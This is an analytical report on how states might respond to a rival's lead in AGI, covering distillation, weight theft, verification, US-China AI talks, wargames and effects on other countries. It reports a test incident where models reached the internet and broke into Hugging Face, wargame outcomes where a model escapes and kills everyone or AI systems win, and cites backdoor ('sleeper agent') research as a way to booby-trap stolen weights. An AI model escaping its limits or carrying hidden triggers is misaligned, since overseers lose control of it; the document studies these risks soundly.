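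ByteDance's founder reportedly banned distillation in 2023 and accepted slower progress as a result, according to *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* (Stan, 2026). ByteDance still became one of China's leading AI developers, so distillation seems to save time without being indispensable, at least for a company that rich.

Distillation also gets around export controls, which restrict chips but not a model's answers. TechRadar's *Chinese military reportedly uses American AI models to train its defense systems* describes one use that worries Washington. But distillation works only while outsiders can query the model. If the leader kept its AGI inside a government laboratory, the follower would have nothing to copy.

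### Stealing the model

A thief who copies a model's weights gets the finished model at once. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Copying it over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take a little over two hours. Developers can slow this down by limiting how fast data can leave their systems. At a thousandth of that speed, the same theft would take about three months, giving the owner much longer to notice.

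Anthropic announced limits of this kind in May 2025. It designed its new protections mainly to stop criminals and other non-state attackers, and did not promise that they would stop the most sophisticated state operations. A RAND report, *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), described five levels of security. It estimated that the highest level, meant to withstand a top-priority operation by the most capable states, would take years of further work and help from governments. A determined great power could therefore probably steal a model from a company with ordinary commercial security, though a leader that knew it had AGI would have strong reasons to improve its security.

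Public cases show that insiders can take valuable material. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing thousands of pages about the company's AI chips and supercomputers to benefit China. In March 2023 someone posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA model online about a week after Meta began sharing it with selected researchers. Neither case involved breaking into a closely guarded frontier model, so they are weak evidence of how hard that would be.

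CNAS advises Washington to prepare to reverse engineer or steal a Chinese AGI. Preparation is the important part, because recruiting an insider or getting into a protected network can take years, which may be longer than China's lead would last. American intelligence would also have to discover that China had AGI and find out where it was.

If the theft worked, the United States could run far more copies of the stolen model than China could, because it has many more chips. China would have too few chips to gain as much from stealing an American model. Theft therefore threatens a Chinese lead more than an American one, so the CNAS advice is sensible for Washington but less useful to Beijing.

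Stealing a model's weights would not give a state the knowledge to make the next model, though, and the weights might be dangerous to use. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to behave badly when they met a hidden trigger, and standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. A leading state that expected theft could plant such a trigger in its own model. Even without one, the thief would have a powerful system but might not know its flaws or how its makers kept it under control.

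### When being second is cheaper

The first state to develop AGI has to spend resources on ideas that fail. Epoch AI estimated that most of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other work rather than the final training of models it released. A follower that learns which methods worked can skip many of those experiments. It also knows that AGI is possible, so it can spend heavily with less fear of wasting the money, and it can learn from the leader's accidents.

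Copying AGI is better than developing it first only if the follower saves more than it loses by waiting. Suppose developing AGI costs the leader 100 and copying it six months later costs the follower 30, a saving of 70. If having AGI is worth 10 a month to the follower, it loses 60 by waiting and is better off copying. If AGI is worth 15 a month, it loses 90 and would have done better to be first.

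This comparison assumes that the leader does no harm with AGI during those six months and that the follower can copy it for 30. Copying would cost more if the leader hid its methods or cut off the follower's supply of chips. The follower would also reach only the level the leader had six months earlier, and the remaining gap could be large if AGI had sped up the leader's research. Waiting is a good strategy for a country that mainly wants a richer economy, but not for one that expects its rival to attack.

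### Holding out without AGI

In nuclear planning, forces that can "ride out" an attack can survive it and still retaliate, so their government doesn't have to launch them at the first warning. Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy applies a similar idea to AI. The United States would make its AI industry resilient enough that an attack would not interrupt its progress, and would develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons as they appear. The aim is to avoid a disaster whichever way the transition to AGI goes and to keep as many options open as possible afterwards, not to win the race or slow it down.

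The strategy is meant for the United States, but a country that is behind needs it even more. Such a country could keep submarines and mobile missiles hidden, move to stronger encryption, and make sure engineers can run power grids by hand. It could also use its own AI to look for flaws in its software before the leader's AI finds them. Its model would be weaker, but it would have full access to the code, while the leader might have to work from outside.

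In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), Brian Jackson of RAND argues that resilience can also be a competitive advantage. He describes the AI competition as a marathon in which countries accumulate gains from AI minus losses from accidents, misuse and disruption. A leader that gained 10 a year from AI but lost 4 to accidents would eventually fall behind a more careful follower that gained 8 and lost 1. The argument works only if accidents do serious but survivable damage and the careful country does not fall too far behind.

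Speed is the main problem for Rideout. Countermeasures have to be ready before the leader can exploit the weaknesses they address, and some take years. American federal agencies, for example, have until 2030 to change their encryption. If the leader's AI found new kinds of attack every few weeks, a follower could spend all its time fixing the weakness exposed by the last one. Rideout is therefore much more promising against a six-month lead in AGI than against a superintelligence that keeps improving.

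Companies may also resist becoming more resilient, because a company racing its competitors won't want to keep spare data centres idle in case China attacks. In his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller, who co-wrote the Rideout strategy, acknowledges that resilience can bring "significant efficiency losses". He adds that the American government has limited influence over the powerful private companies that would have to accept them.

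Mueller also thinks that most protective measures do little to threaten a rival. That seems right for spare chips and backup power. It is less clear for weapons designed to defeat a rival's drones or missiles, because the rival may worry that they could support an attack. Even with a perfect version of Rideout, a country might survive the arrival of AGI and then fall steadily further behind economically, and Rideout would not protect it from a superintelligence that nobody controlled.

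Still, resilience helps whether or not AGI arrives soon, and a follower can build it without its rival's permission. Resilience also makes coming second less frightening, which weakens the incentive to race.

### Why a promise of restraint is hard to believe

A leader could try to calm the follower by promising not to use AGI against it, but could break that promise once the follower was too weak to respond. In the earlier example, where two states divided something worth 100 and each would lose 15 in a war, the leader had no reason to honour a deal that gave the follower 40 once it had AGI.

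A promise becomes more believable if the leader gives up something it cannot take back. Suppose the leader shared its AGI so fully that the follower's chance of winning a war stayed at 50 percent. War would then be worth 50 − 15 = 35 to the leader and keeping the deal would be worth 60, so the leader would keep its word out of self-interest.

If the leader shared its model by letting the follower use it in the leader's own data centres, the leader could switch off access in a crisis. Handing over the weights would reassure the follower more, because the follower could keep them, but the leader would like this option less because it would be giving up its lead and arming a rival.

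A joint project would go further. Governments already share expensive scientific machines, such as the particle accelerators at CERN near Geneva. If both states paid for an AGI project and had staff in every team, neither would need to guess what the other was building. But either could leave with what it had learned and start its own project. They would also still have to agree on what the AGI should do. Medical research would be easy to agree on, but fundamental physics would be harder because it might lead to new weapons.

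Mueller suggests offering benefits that continue only while both sides behave well. For example, a leader could give the follower new medicines and technical help every year in return for restraint on espionage. This gives the follower a reason to keep its side of the bargain, but the leader can still stop providing the benefits. He also warns that reputations change slowly, so a few acts of restraint will not reassure a government that has feared its rival for decades.

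The best time to bargain is before anyone has AGI. At that point, neither side can be sure of winning, so both might accept limits as insurance against losing, and the state that is behind still has enough power to make the leader listen. But governments may not take the danger seriously until one of them is clearly ahead.

### What inspectors would have to see

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, explain why inspection is harder for AI than for nuclear technology. Nuclear plants are few, specialised and separate from most of the economy, so an inspector who visits one learns little about the country's tanks or aircraft. AI's military and civilian uses look almost identical, and it is spreading through both the economy and the armed forces. Inspectors might have to examine a model's algorithms, training data and military uses, which would reveal secrets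 that a rival could exploit. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone" for arms control and think a proposal to copy the International Atomic Energy Agency for AI models is fundamentally flawed.

Limits on computing power might avoid part of the problem, because inspectors can count chips without reading a model's secrets. But they would also need to know what the chips were doing. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that each chip occasionally store a digital fingerprint of the weights it was training, while the developer kept a record of the whole training run. Inspectors would compare the fingerprints from randomly chosen chips with this record, and repeat small parts of the training to check that the record was genuine. They could do this at a site that both governments trusted, without taking the model away.

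Random checks of chips can be quite effective at exposing a secret project. If the project used 1 percent of a country's declared chips, inspecting 300 of them at random would give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one that the project used (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). But the method covers only chips that inspectors know about, and smuggling already makes it uncertain how many chips a country has. It also works best against large training runs. A state that had finished training its AGI could break an agreement just by running more copies, or by finding better algorithms that needed fewer chips.

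Two governments could also fit large data centres with locks that need a key from each of them, much as some nuclear weapons will not work without an outside code. Neither could then start a large project alone. These methods still need development and testing. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, published on the blog Noahpinion, calls for faster work on verification technology for parties that do not trust each other.

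Vaynman and Volpe would rather make military uses of AI easier to recognise than restrict AI itself. They propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would require military AI systems to carry digital watermarks, use special hardware or run on separate networks. Members would share military AI only with countries that followed the same rules. Companies would have a reason to join because membership could give them access to government contracts and foreign markets.

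Long-range rockets offer a precedent for making weapons easier to distinguish from similar technology. In the early 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union launched missiles and satellites from similar sites. By the 1970s, they had put missiles in underground silos and kept space rockets above ground, which made the two distinguishable by satellite. Both governments had made these changes for other reasons, but the changes made arms control easier.

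The comparison has limits, since leaving out a watermark is much easier than hiding a missile silo. A cartel also suits states that are roughly equal. Vaynman and Volpe assume that the great powers will reach major milestones at about the same time and that everyone will hear about breakthroughs fairly soon. A state that had secretly become the only one with AGI would have little reason to join. Its civilian AI might also be what its rivals feared most. The cartel could therefore help prevent misunderstandings before AGI, but it would do much less to restrain a leader afterwards.

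### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The two governments are far from any such agreement. They held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the delegations were badly matched because the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, notes that more than two years then passed without another round.

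Trump and Xi agreed to start a new government dialogue on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026 (Zhu, 2026, *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table*). The two sides planned the first talks for mid-September, with the US Treasury in the lead (Chen, 2026, *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*). Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges, held during wider trade talks, as candid and constructive.

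At their next summit, in Washington later that month, the two countries formally established the dialogue, planned another exchange for November, and agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The White House called these "SI incidents", while the Chinese government called them "AI incidents" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

US Treasury Secretary Bessent said on November 10 that he also expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, the two governments still had not said publicly who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*.

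When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, Trump said they favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The two sides also have an understanding that humans should take part in military decisions, but neither has explained how it would work, Udinmwen reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

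The United States and China kept competing while their presidents held talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington tightened its chip controls, including on computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. AsiaOne reports that Bessent called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. The presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

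A warning channel could be valuable even if it limits nothing. The hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 gave leaders a way to ask questions in a crisis, though it removed no missiles. An AI channel could help one government explain that a runaway model, not its army, had attacked the other's networks. But it would not make a leader's promise of restraint more credible, because neither side has agreed to inspections or given anything up. *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, from the Asia Society, warns that without agencies able to test models and act on the results, the leaders' support will produce "a channel rather than a process".

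### A limit set by the companies

In November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed a limit on AI capability. Any such limit needs a measure that every developer can apply to its own models.

One measure an agreement could use is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so the agreement could require developers to prove that they had good safeguards before going below a set level.

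Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which describes measures like perplexity as independent of reinforcement learning. A company that had reached the limit could therefore use more reinforcement learning to make its model better at solving problems without changing its official score. This is a serious objection to using perplexity alone, though developers could combine it with tests of hacking or research skills.

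The larger problem for governments is that a limit helps whoever is behind. If American companies stopped for six months to prove that their safeguards worked, Chinese companies six months behind could reach the same level in that time. The Chinese government would have good reason to welcome the pause, but the US government would have little reason to enforce it unless Chinese companies had to stop at the same point and American inspectors could check that they had.

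## What exercises and scenarios have shown

No government has yet had to respond to a rival with AGI, so the nearest thing to experience is a tabletop exercise. Organisers gather people who know how governments or AI companies work, describe an imaginary crisis and ask what they would do.

An exercise can show how informed people reason when they hear that a rival may get ahead, including which facts they ask for and which options they reject. But the organisers decide what the AI can do and often how the other side responds, so the outcome cannot show what would really happen. The players also know that nobody will die, and they have only hours to settle questions that a government might debate for weeks.

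Exercises have sometimes predicted events correctly. In September 1964, a Pentagon war game called SIGMA II suggested that bombing North Vietnam would not make it give in and would draw in American ground troops. The United States began sustained bombing the following March, with roughly those results. But the designers of SIGMA II understood aircraft and armies well, while the designers of an AGI exercise have to invent the capabilities of the AGI, which are the most important part of the scenario.

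### RAND's Day After AGI exercises

RAND's Day After AGI exercises imitate a meeting of the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the American president on national security. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour meeting of ten to sixteen people, whom RAND chooses for their careers and knowledge, led by a facilitator who plays the national security advisor. The players hear about a crisis and recommend a response, and then further news changes the situation. Rich Girven of RAND counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, with more than 1,400 player hours.

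*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of the scenario closest to a rival developing AGI. The players first heard from American intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party had decided on a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. They then learned that a leading American company had crossed a performance threshold that it claimed was AGI, and so wanted direct government support.

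The players had to judge whether China could do this in a year and whether the American company had really done it already. They often recommended capital investment and looser energy regulations to help American companies, and they also saw opportunities to give the companies sensitive or even classified data.

Players disagreed about what China would gain by being first. Those who believed in a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required the government to bypass its usual procedures. Players' views on this advantage also affected how seriously they considered measures that might help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous. Those who worried more about AI safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with Beijing.

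This fits Burdette and Demelash's finding that the risk of preventive attack is highest when leaders expect AGI to bring decisive advantages. But the exercise cannot show that the belief caused the aggressive advice. A player who already wanted to confront China might have been more inclined to believe in a first-mover advantage. To test this, RAND could tell half the groups that a lead would last and the other half that it would fade, then compare their advice.

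The players who saw the most to lose also wanted to act fastest, which would leave little time to check whether they were right. Participants wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether an AGI lead would last. That would be difficult because, in Sytsma's economic model, whether a lead lasts depends on feedbacks that take years to measure.

The scenario in Two Moonshots is also milder than one in which China has AGI and the United States does not. China had only a plan, and by the second turn an American company claimed to have succeeded. The exercise therefore shows how people advising an American president reason about possibly losing when their side is probably ahead.

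### When players do not know whom to blame

In the Robot Insurgency scenario, which RAND ran four times, a massive cyberattack hit the United States and the government struggled to identify the attacker. Smith and colleagues found that players wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI system acting on its own. About a week later in game time, the players learned that the attackers were AI agents that nobody controlled. A president who had already retaliated against China would have started a conflict over an attack China did not carry out.

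A much smaller incident of this kind happened in July 2026. According to CSIS's *Red Kraken*, OpenAI publicly revealed that its own models had found internet access during a cybersecurity test and broken into Hugging Face, a popular online AI community. A government with a secret AGI might be much slower to admit that it had lost control, and its rival would have to guess what had happened in the meantime.

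*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises with 119 participants. In the scenario, someone accidentally releases an AI-generated virus that causes a pandemic, and several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. The players' advice again depended on whether they thought AI had made existing biological threats worse or created an entirely new situation. Neither scenario involves a state with an AGI lead, but both suggest that officials would begin a crisis by arguing about what the technology can do.

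### Intelligence Rising

Players in the RAND exercises advise one government, and the facilitators supply everyone else's moves. In Intelligence Rising, a game that researchers began developing in 2018, teams play rival governments and technology companies and respond to one another. They compete for researchers, computing power and data, and each team decides how much of its resources to devote to safety. In 2024, the developers published the lessons facilitators drew from 43 games over four years.

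In the exercises, a race usually developed. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) reports that companies stressed safety to governments but often neglected it in their own work. Governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying transformative AI, and the developers became more worried about this over time. Chip supply disruptions slowed AI down but did not stop it, and they made the world less stable. Players also reached international agreements, though these did not always hold.

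These lessons are the facilitators' impressions, so readers cannot turn "sometimes" into a probability. Still, the games give some support to the theory that a state facing decline is the most likely to attack, since the players could have accepted second place instead.

TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks*, published in August 2025, describes a game held in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. In the game's version of 2026, the American team blocked all chip exports to China. The moderator then announced that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan had become more likely.

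The moderator, rather than the Chinese team, decided that losing access to chips made an invasion more likely, so the result reflects the designers' theory of how Beijing would respond. The theory is plausible. The United States has restricted exports of the best AI chips to China since October 2022, and China has not invaded Taiwan, but this is a weak test of the theory because the players in Paris went further than the United States has, and a higher risk of war does not necessarily lead to war.

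Later in the game, human-level AI came within reach by 2027, but no team had spent anything on safety research that turn, and the moderator told them that an AI catastrophe was now inevitable. One team eventually deployed a powerful model without being sure it was safe. The model improved itself, escaped and killed everyone with new nanotechnology.

The nonprofit behind the game thinks that very powerful AI will arrive within a few years and will probably be dangerous, and TIME points out that the rules are based on that view. Ross Gruetzemacher, the moderator, wanted players to leave with a stronger sense of how quickly things can go wrong. So the extinction at the end is no evidence that AGI would kill everyone. The players' neglect of safety is more interesting, because they could have spent money on it. But they were competing for a prize that the designers had made enormous, and they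 may have found building more fun than testing.

### Changing which country wants to stop

Two runs of another tabletop exercise, AI Futures, show how much the result can depend on which side wants to slow down. In one run, the American government was competent and very worried about losing control of AI, so it proposed an international pause. China made a counterproposal, but even its economic partners, such as Brazil, were too afraid of opposing the United States to support it. China accepted a deal that gave it a share of the benefits, and humans kept control.

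In the other run, China was the competent and worried government. It considered both loss of control and American dominance unacceptable. But it had little to offer an American government that was ahead and did not share its fears, and the AI systems eventually won.

Two runs with different players are weak evidence, and the exercise started the United States with far more computing power. China also had only about nine months before superintelligence arrived, and one experienced participant thought China could have pushed much harder for a deal early on. But the contrast makes sense, because the country that is behind benefits from a limit on AI and gives up nothing by asking for one.

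### Exercises in Europe and Canada

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, July 2026) describes exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each country, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional frontier model that the players' own government had backed, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards, so pressuring FlowGPT's developer no longer solved the problem.

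The officials could not evaluate the model themselves and had to rely on what its developer told them. They also found it awkward to act against a company the state had publicly supported. They debated whether to share intelligence only with trusted allies or more widely, even with potential adversaries. They also found that international negotiations were too slow to help during the crisis.

Both the American and the European players wanted their governments to be able to judge an AI system without relying on the company that had made it. The Americans' scenario was about staying ahead of China, while the Europeans' was about coping with a model already in circulation. Because RAND and its partners chose the subject, this difference does not show that Europeans care less about the race.

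A Canadian exercise in spring 2025 covered a wider range of possibilities. The Centre for International Governance Innovation held a full-day session with the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister. *AI National Security Scenarios*, which grew out of that session, recommends preparing for the full range of AI futures, and the risks it lists include the decline of countries that adopt AI slowly. Canada is not in the race to develop AGI, so slow adoption is a more immediate danger for it than losing that race.

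### Planning for several futures

RAND's *How AI Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025) presents eight written scenarios that draw on interviews with 26 experts. They differ in how centralised AGI development is and in who gains power from it. The United States leads in "The New '90s", AGI development stops in "The Corked Bottle", and in another scenario fear alone is enough to start a war.

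The "Cold War 2" scenario is the most relevant to a rival's lead. In it, decentralised development of AGI empowers America's rivals, especially China, so the United States can lose ground even though nobody has a monopoly. This differs from the usual fear that China will win a race and dominate everyone else. Chip controls or a crash programme might do little to stop the United States losing ground if capable models were already available everywhere.

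Most race exercises assume that someone will get AGI. CFG's *Advanced AI possible futures*, a set of scenarios from a European think tank, includes a "Plateau" in which AI stalls before reaching AGI and models in 2026 still make mistakes on basic reasoning tasks. Actual progress in 2026 was far faster, so this version of the plateau is already out of date, although AI could still plateau at a higher capability. AI scenarios become outdated quickly, and a government that keeps using old ones may prepare for the wrong conditions.

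The American government has also held exercises. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told TIME that he began planning for AGI across several departments in 2022. Officials met in the White House Situation Room and tried to anticipate what the United States and China would do. The results are classified.

Sullivan later co-wrote *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a *Foreign Affairs* essay that offers a way to plan without knowing which forecast is right. It is built on three questions: whether AI will progress to superintelligence or level off, whether rivals can easily copy breakthroughs, and whether China is really racing for the frontier. With two possible answers to each, there are eight possible worlds. A government can work out a strategy for each world, look for measures that help in most of them, and watch for signs of which one it is in.

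For example, better protection for power grids would be useful in all eight worlds. A crash programme to beat China makes most sense in only one, where superintelligence is coming, breakthroughs are hard to copy and China is racing. The chance of that world depends on how likely each of those three conditions is, so it isn't necessarily one in eight. If a government gave each condition an independent 80 percent chance, the chance of all three would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 percent. At 50 percent each, it would be 12.5 percent. The method shows which beliefs a policy depends on, but the government still has to decide how likely they are.

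RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* argues for putting more weight on the hardest cases, because American governments could often see trouble coming but failed to plan for its most difficult forms, such as Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Planning for the worst is good advice for emergencies but a poor guide to how fast to develop AI, because people disagree about what the worst case is. Someone who most fears Chinese domination would speed up, while someone who most fears losing control of AI would slow down.

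### What the designers put in

Several patterns recur across the exercises, but the designers produced some of them by their choice of rules and scenarios:

| Pattern | Where it appeared | What the designers had already decided |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in a first-mover advantage went with more aggressive advice | Two Moonshots | China had a crash programme, but players judged for themselves what being first was worth |
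| Teams neglected safety | Intelligence Rising | Teams competed for a huge prize with limited resources |
| Governments that were behind sometimes used force | Intelligence Rising | The leader's AI could transform the world |
| Blocking chip exports made an invasion of Taiwan more likely | The Paris game | The moderator set the odds |
| Officials wanted better ways to judge AI systems | RAND exercises in the United States and Europe | The scenarios included technical claims that were hard to check |

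The link between belief and aggressive advice is the most useful result for predicting how a follower might behave, because the players supplied the belief themselves. The Taiwan result is the least useful. The Paris exercise was another game of Intelligence Rising, so it does not independently confirm what the facilitators saw in earlier games.

Taiwan appears often in these games partly because designers choose it as the setting. ThreatCluster's *AI-Enabled Cyberattacks Simulated in Taiwan Crisis War Game* (2026) describes a July 2026 game in which American lawmakers faced a Taiwan crisis and Chinese hackers used AI to attack American ports, railways and airports. The game tested how the lawmakers would respond to such attacks, not whether an AI race would cause the crisis. When Americans or Europeans play China in any of these games, they act on their own ideas of how Beijing thinks.

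In August 2026, CNAS recommended an exercise on how and when Washington might try to block a Chinese AGI project. The exercise would put American officials in the position of a government that expects to be second, which Two Moonshots did only in part. The organisers would learn more if they changed one assumption at a time. They could tell some groups that China was six months ahead and others that it was two years ahead, and leave a few unsure whether China had AGI at all.

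## What a lead would mean for all other countries

Most countries will not be the first or second to build AGI. The risks they face depend on their relations with the country that leads. Japan and Germany, for example, would be allies of the leader if the United States is first, but allies of the follower if China is first.

| Group | Examples if the United States leads | Main advantage | Main danger |
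|---|---|---|---|
| Allies of the leader | Japan, Germany, Britain | Early access and military protection | The leader can withdraw both |
| Partners of the follower | North Korea, Pakistan | The follower needs friends | Their protector is losing ground |
| Unaligned middle powers | India, Brazil, Indonesia | They can buy from both sides | Neither side owes them anything |
| Poor countries | Malawi, Nepal | They have few experts, so cheap expertise helps them most | Cheap labour loses its value and they have little to bargain with |

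*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) defines an AI middle power as a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer but can influence how companies use AI there through its market, regional weight or regulation. Most poor countries have less influence than that.

Allies of the country that is behind could be in more danger than that country itself. Nuclear weapons protect the state that owns them, but they protect its allies only if it is willing to risk its own cities to defend those allies. If China led, Taiwan would be in danger even while American cities were safe, and Japan might have to choose between accommodating Beijing and acquiring its own nuclear weapons.

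### Access that someone else can withdraw

In April 2026, Anthropic decided that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too good at hacking to release publicly. It gave the model to about 50 organisations so they could find and fix flaws in their own software. The British government's AI Security Institute tested Mythos and called it "substantially more capable at cyber offence than any model we have previously assessed", according to techpartner.news' *Banking industry scrambles for Anthropic's Mythos as global regulators review risks*.

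Large American banks got access to Anthropic's Mythos model first, and Reuters' *Anthropic plans to provide Mythos access to European banks soon, sources say* (2026) describes banks elsewhere rushing to get it too. The Next Web reports that Germany's central bank publicly urged the EU to demand access. In India, payment companies such as Razorpay pressed Anthropic to let them test their systems with the model, according to Bloomberg's *Nervous Indian Fintechs Push Anthropic for Access to Mythos* (2026). Retail Banker International reports that India's national payments body also sought early access along with a few banks. None of these institutions had a right to the model, so they could only ask for access.

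Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more partners, based in more than 15 countries, on June 2. Ten days later the US government ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including the company's own employees. Because Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, it switched the models off for everyone. The Commerce Department ended the controls on June 30, according to Digital Policy Alert. Fortune (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had spent the time making sure Fable was in "alignment" with American interests.

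British banks were still waiting for access to Mythos in mid-July. In Seers's *UK banks' lack of Mythos access a wake-up call*, a government adviser says that very few banks in Britain had it, and that these were mostly local branches of American banks. *Locked in*, published in November by the British think tank IPPR, adds that Washington has asked AI companies to hold back new models from the AI Security Institute, which had tested Mythos.

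The June order treated British and Chinese citizens alike, so being an ally gave no protection. But there is no sign that Washington wanted anything from its allies in return for restoring access. Anthropic believed the order was a response to a method of getting around Fable's safeguards. The case is good evidence that a leading country can cut off the rest of the world in an afternoon, but weaker evidence that it would do so to extract concessions. In *AI Grand Strategy & The Rest of the World*, Leicht describes how a great power could offer a country exclusive access to its AI in exchange for natural resources or manufacturing capacity, and so shut its rival out of that market.

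Eighteen days without a new model did little lasting harm. A country that had run its hospitals and tax offices on a foreign AGI for five years, and no longer employed people who could do the work, would be much easier to pressure.

China also proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies on October 16, 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft covers the deployment of restricted models abroad but not the use of Chinese models through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It exempts technology that is already public and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would stay freely exportable. So the draft is much milder than the American order of June. It would matter most to countries that want to run Chinese models in their own data centres, as a government would if it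 wanted to be safe from a cut-off.

### Defence and cyber security

A country without the best model is most vulnerable in the months after its enemies get a comparable model. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. If criminals could use such a model in December and a bank got its own copy the following March, the bank would be exposed for three months to flaws it could not find itself.

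Countries without access still get some of the benefit. Project Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June, and many of these partners maintain software used around the world. A bank in Nairobi gets the repaired version in an ordinary update, but it gets no help with software its own staff wrote. Anthropic says the slowest step is now checking and repairing the flaws, which takes skilled people.

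Military models are harder to share. Leicht expects that countries may need near-frontier AI to defend themselves against AI-powered attacks while state-run projects in the great powers withhold it. He notes that some American policy writers already question sharing AI even within the Five Eyes alliance. The United States has stopped sharing with a close ally before. British scientists helped build the atomic bomb, but in 1946 Congress passed a law that ended nuclear cooperation with Britain. The British tested their own bomb in 1952, and full cooperation resumed only in 1958. If Britain had to wait twelve years, an ally today shouldn't assume it will get military AGI during a lead that lasts only months.

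### What economists expect from ordinary AI

The most detailed estimates for different regions come from Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Impact of AI*, a working paper from the International Monetary Fund (IMF). The model depends on how many jobs AI can affect in each region, how ready the region is to use it, and whether it can get the technology. The figures are the percentage by which AI raises output after ten years:

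| Region | If AI raises productivity a lot | If it raises productivity a little |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 5.4 | 1.8 |
| Other advanced economies outside Europe | 4.7 | 1.6 |
| EU and Switzerland | 4.4 | 1.5 |
| China | 3.5 | 1.2 |
| Emerging economies in Latin America, the Middle East and Africa | 3.2 | 1.1 |
| Emerging economies in Asia | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Low-income countries | 2.7 | 0.9 |

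Every region gains, and the United States gains twice as much as the poorest countries. If emerging and poor countries other than China had only limited access to AI technology, their gain would shrink by about one percentage point on average, or roughly a third. In this model, access matters less than having suitable jobs and infrastructure. Better preparation would narrow the gap but not close it.

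These estimates are for useful software, not AGI. An extra 5.4 percent over ten years is about half a percentage point a year. The model has no unemployment, so it cannot show what happens if AI replaces workers instead of helping them. Low-income countries gain little in the model, partly because AI affects only 26 percent of their jobs, compared with 60 percent in advanced economies. With AGI, this lower exposure might protect farmers and builders until capable robots became cheap.

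Countries that adopt AI early also gain most in other models. *AI meets trade*, a working paper from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), estimates that AI will add between 0.1 and 0.95 percentage points to annual growth in income per person, depending on the country. In its model, slow adopters benefit from cheap imports that other countries make with AI, but their own firms become less competitive. In another IMF paper, *AI and Economic Divergence in Asia*, Che, Xin and Yoshida (2026) expect the better-prepared Asian economies to adopt AI earlier and pull ahead. They say this divergence would be temporary but could last a long time.

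If the world split into rival blocs, countries behind in AI would be hurt most. *Global Reallocation of Capital in the Era of Geo-Economic Fragmentation* (2026) estimates that their welfare losses would be 4.0 to 8.8 times those of countries advanced in AI. Countries that are behind rely more on imported AI equipment, which conflict makes more expensive. Their firms can also borrow less against their assets, so they cut investment more when a shock hits.

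### When a country imports its workers

If AI agents can do the work of accountants and support staff, a country that buys them is importing labour. *Burning the Bridge* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) examines when this makes a small country poorer, using Brazil and Mexico as examples.

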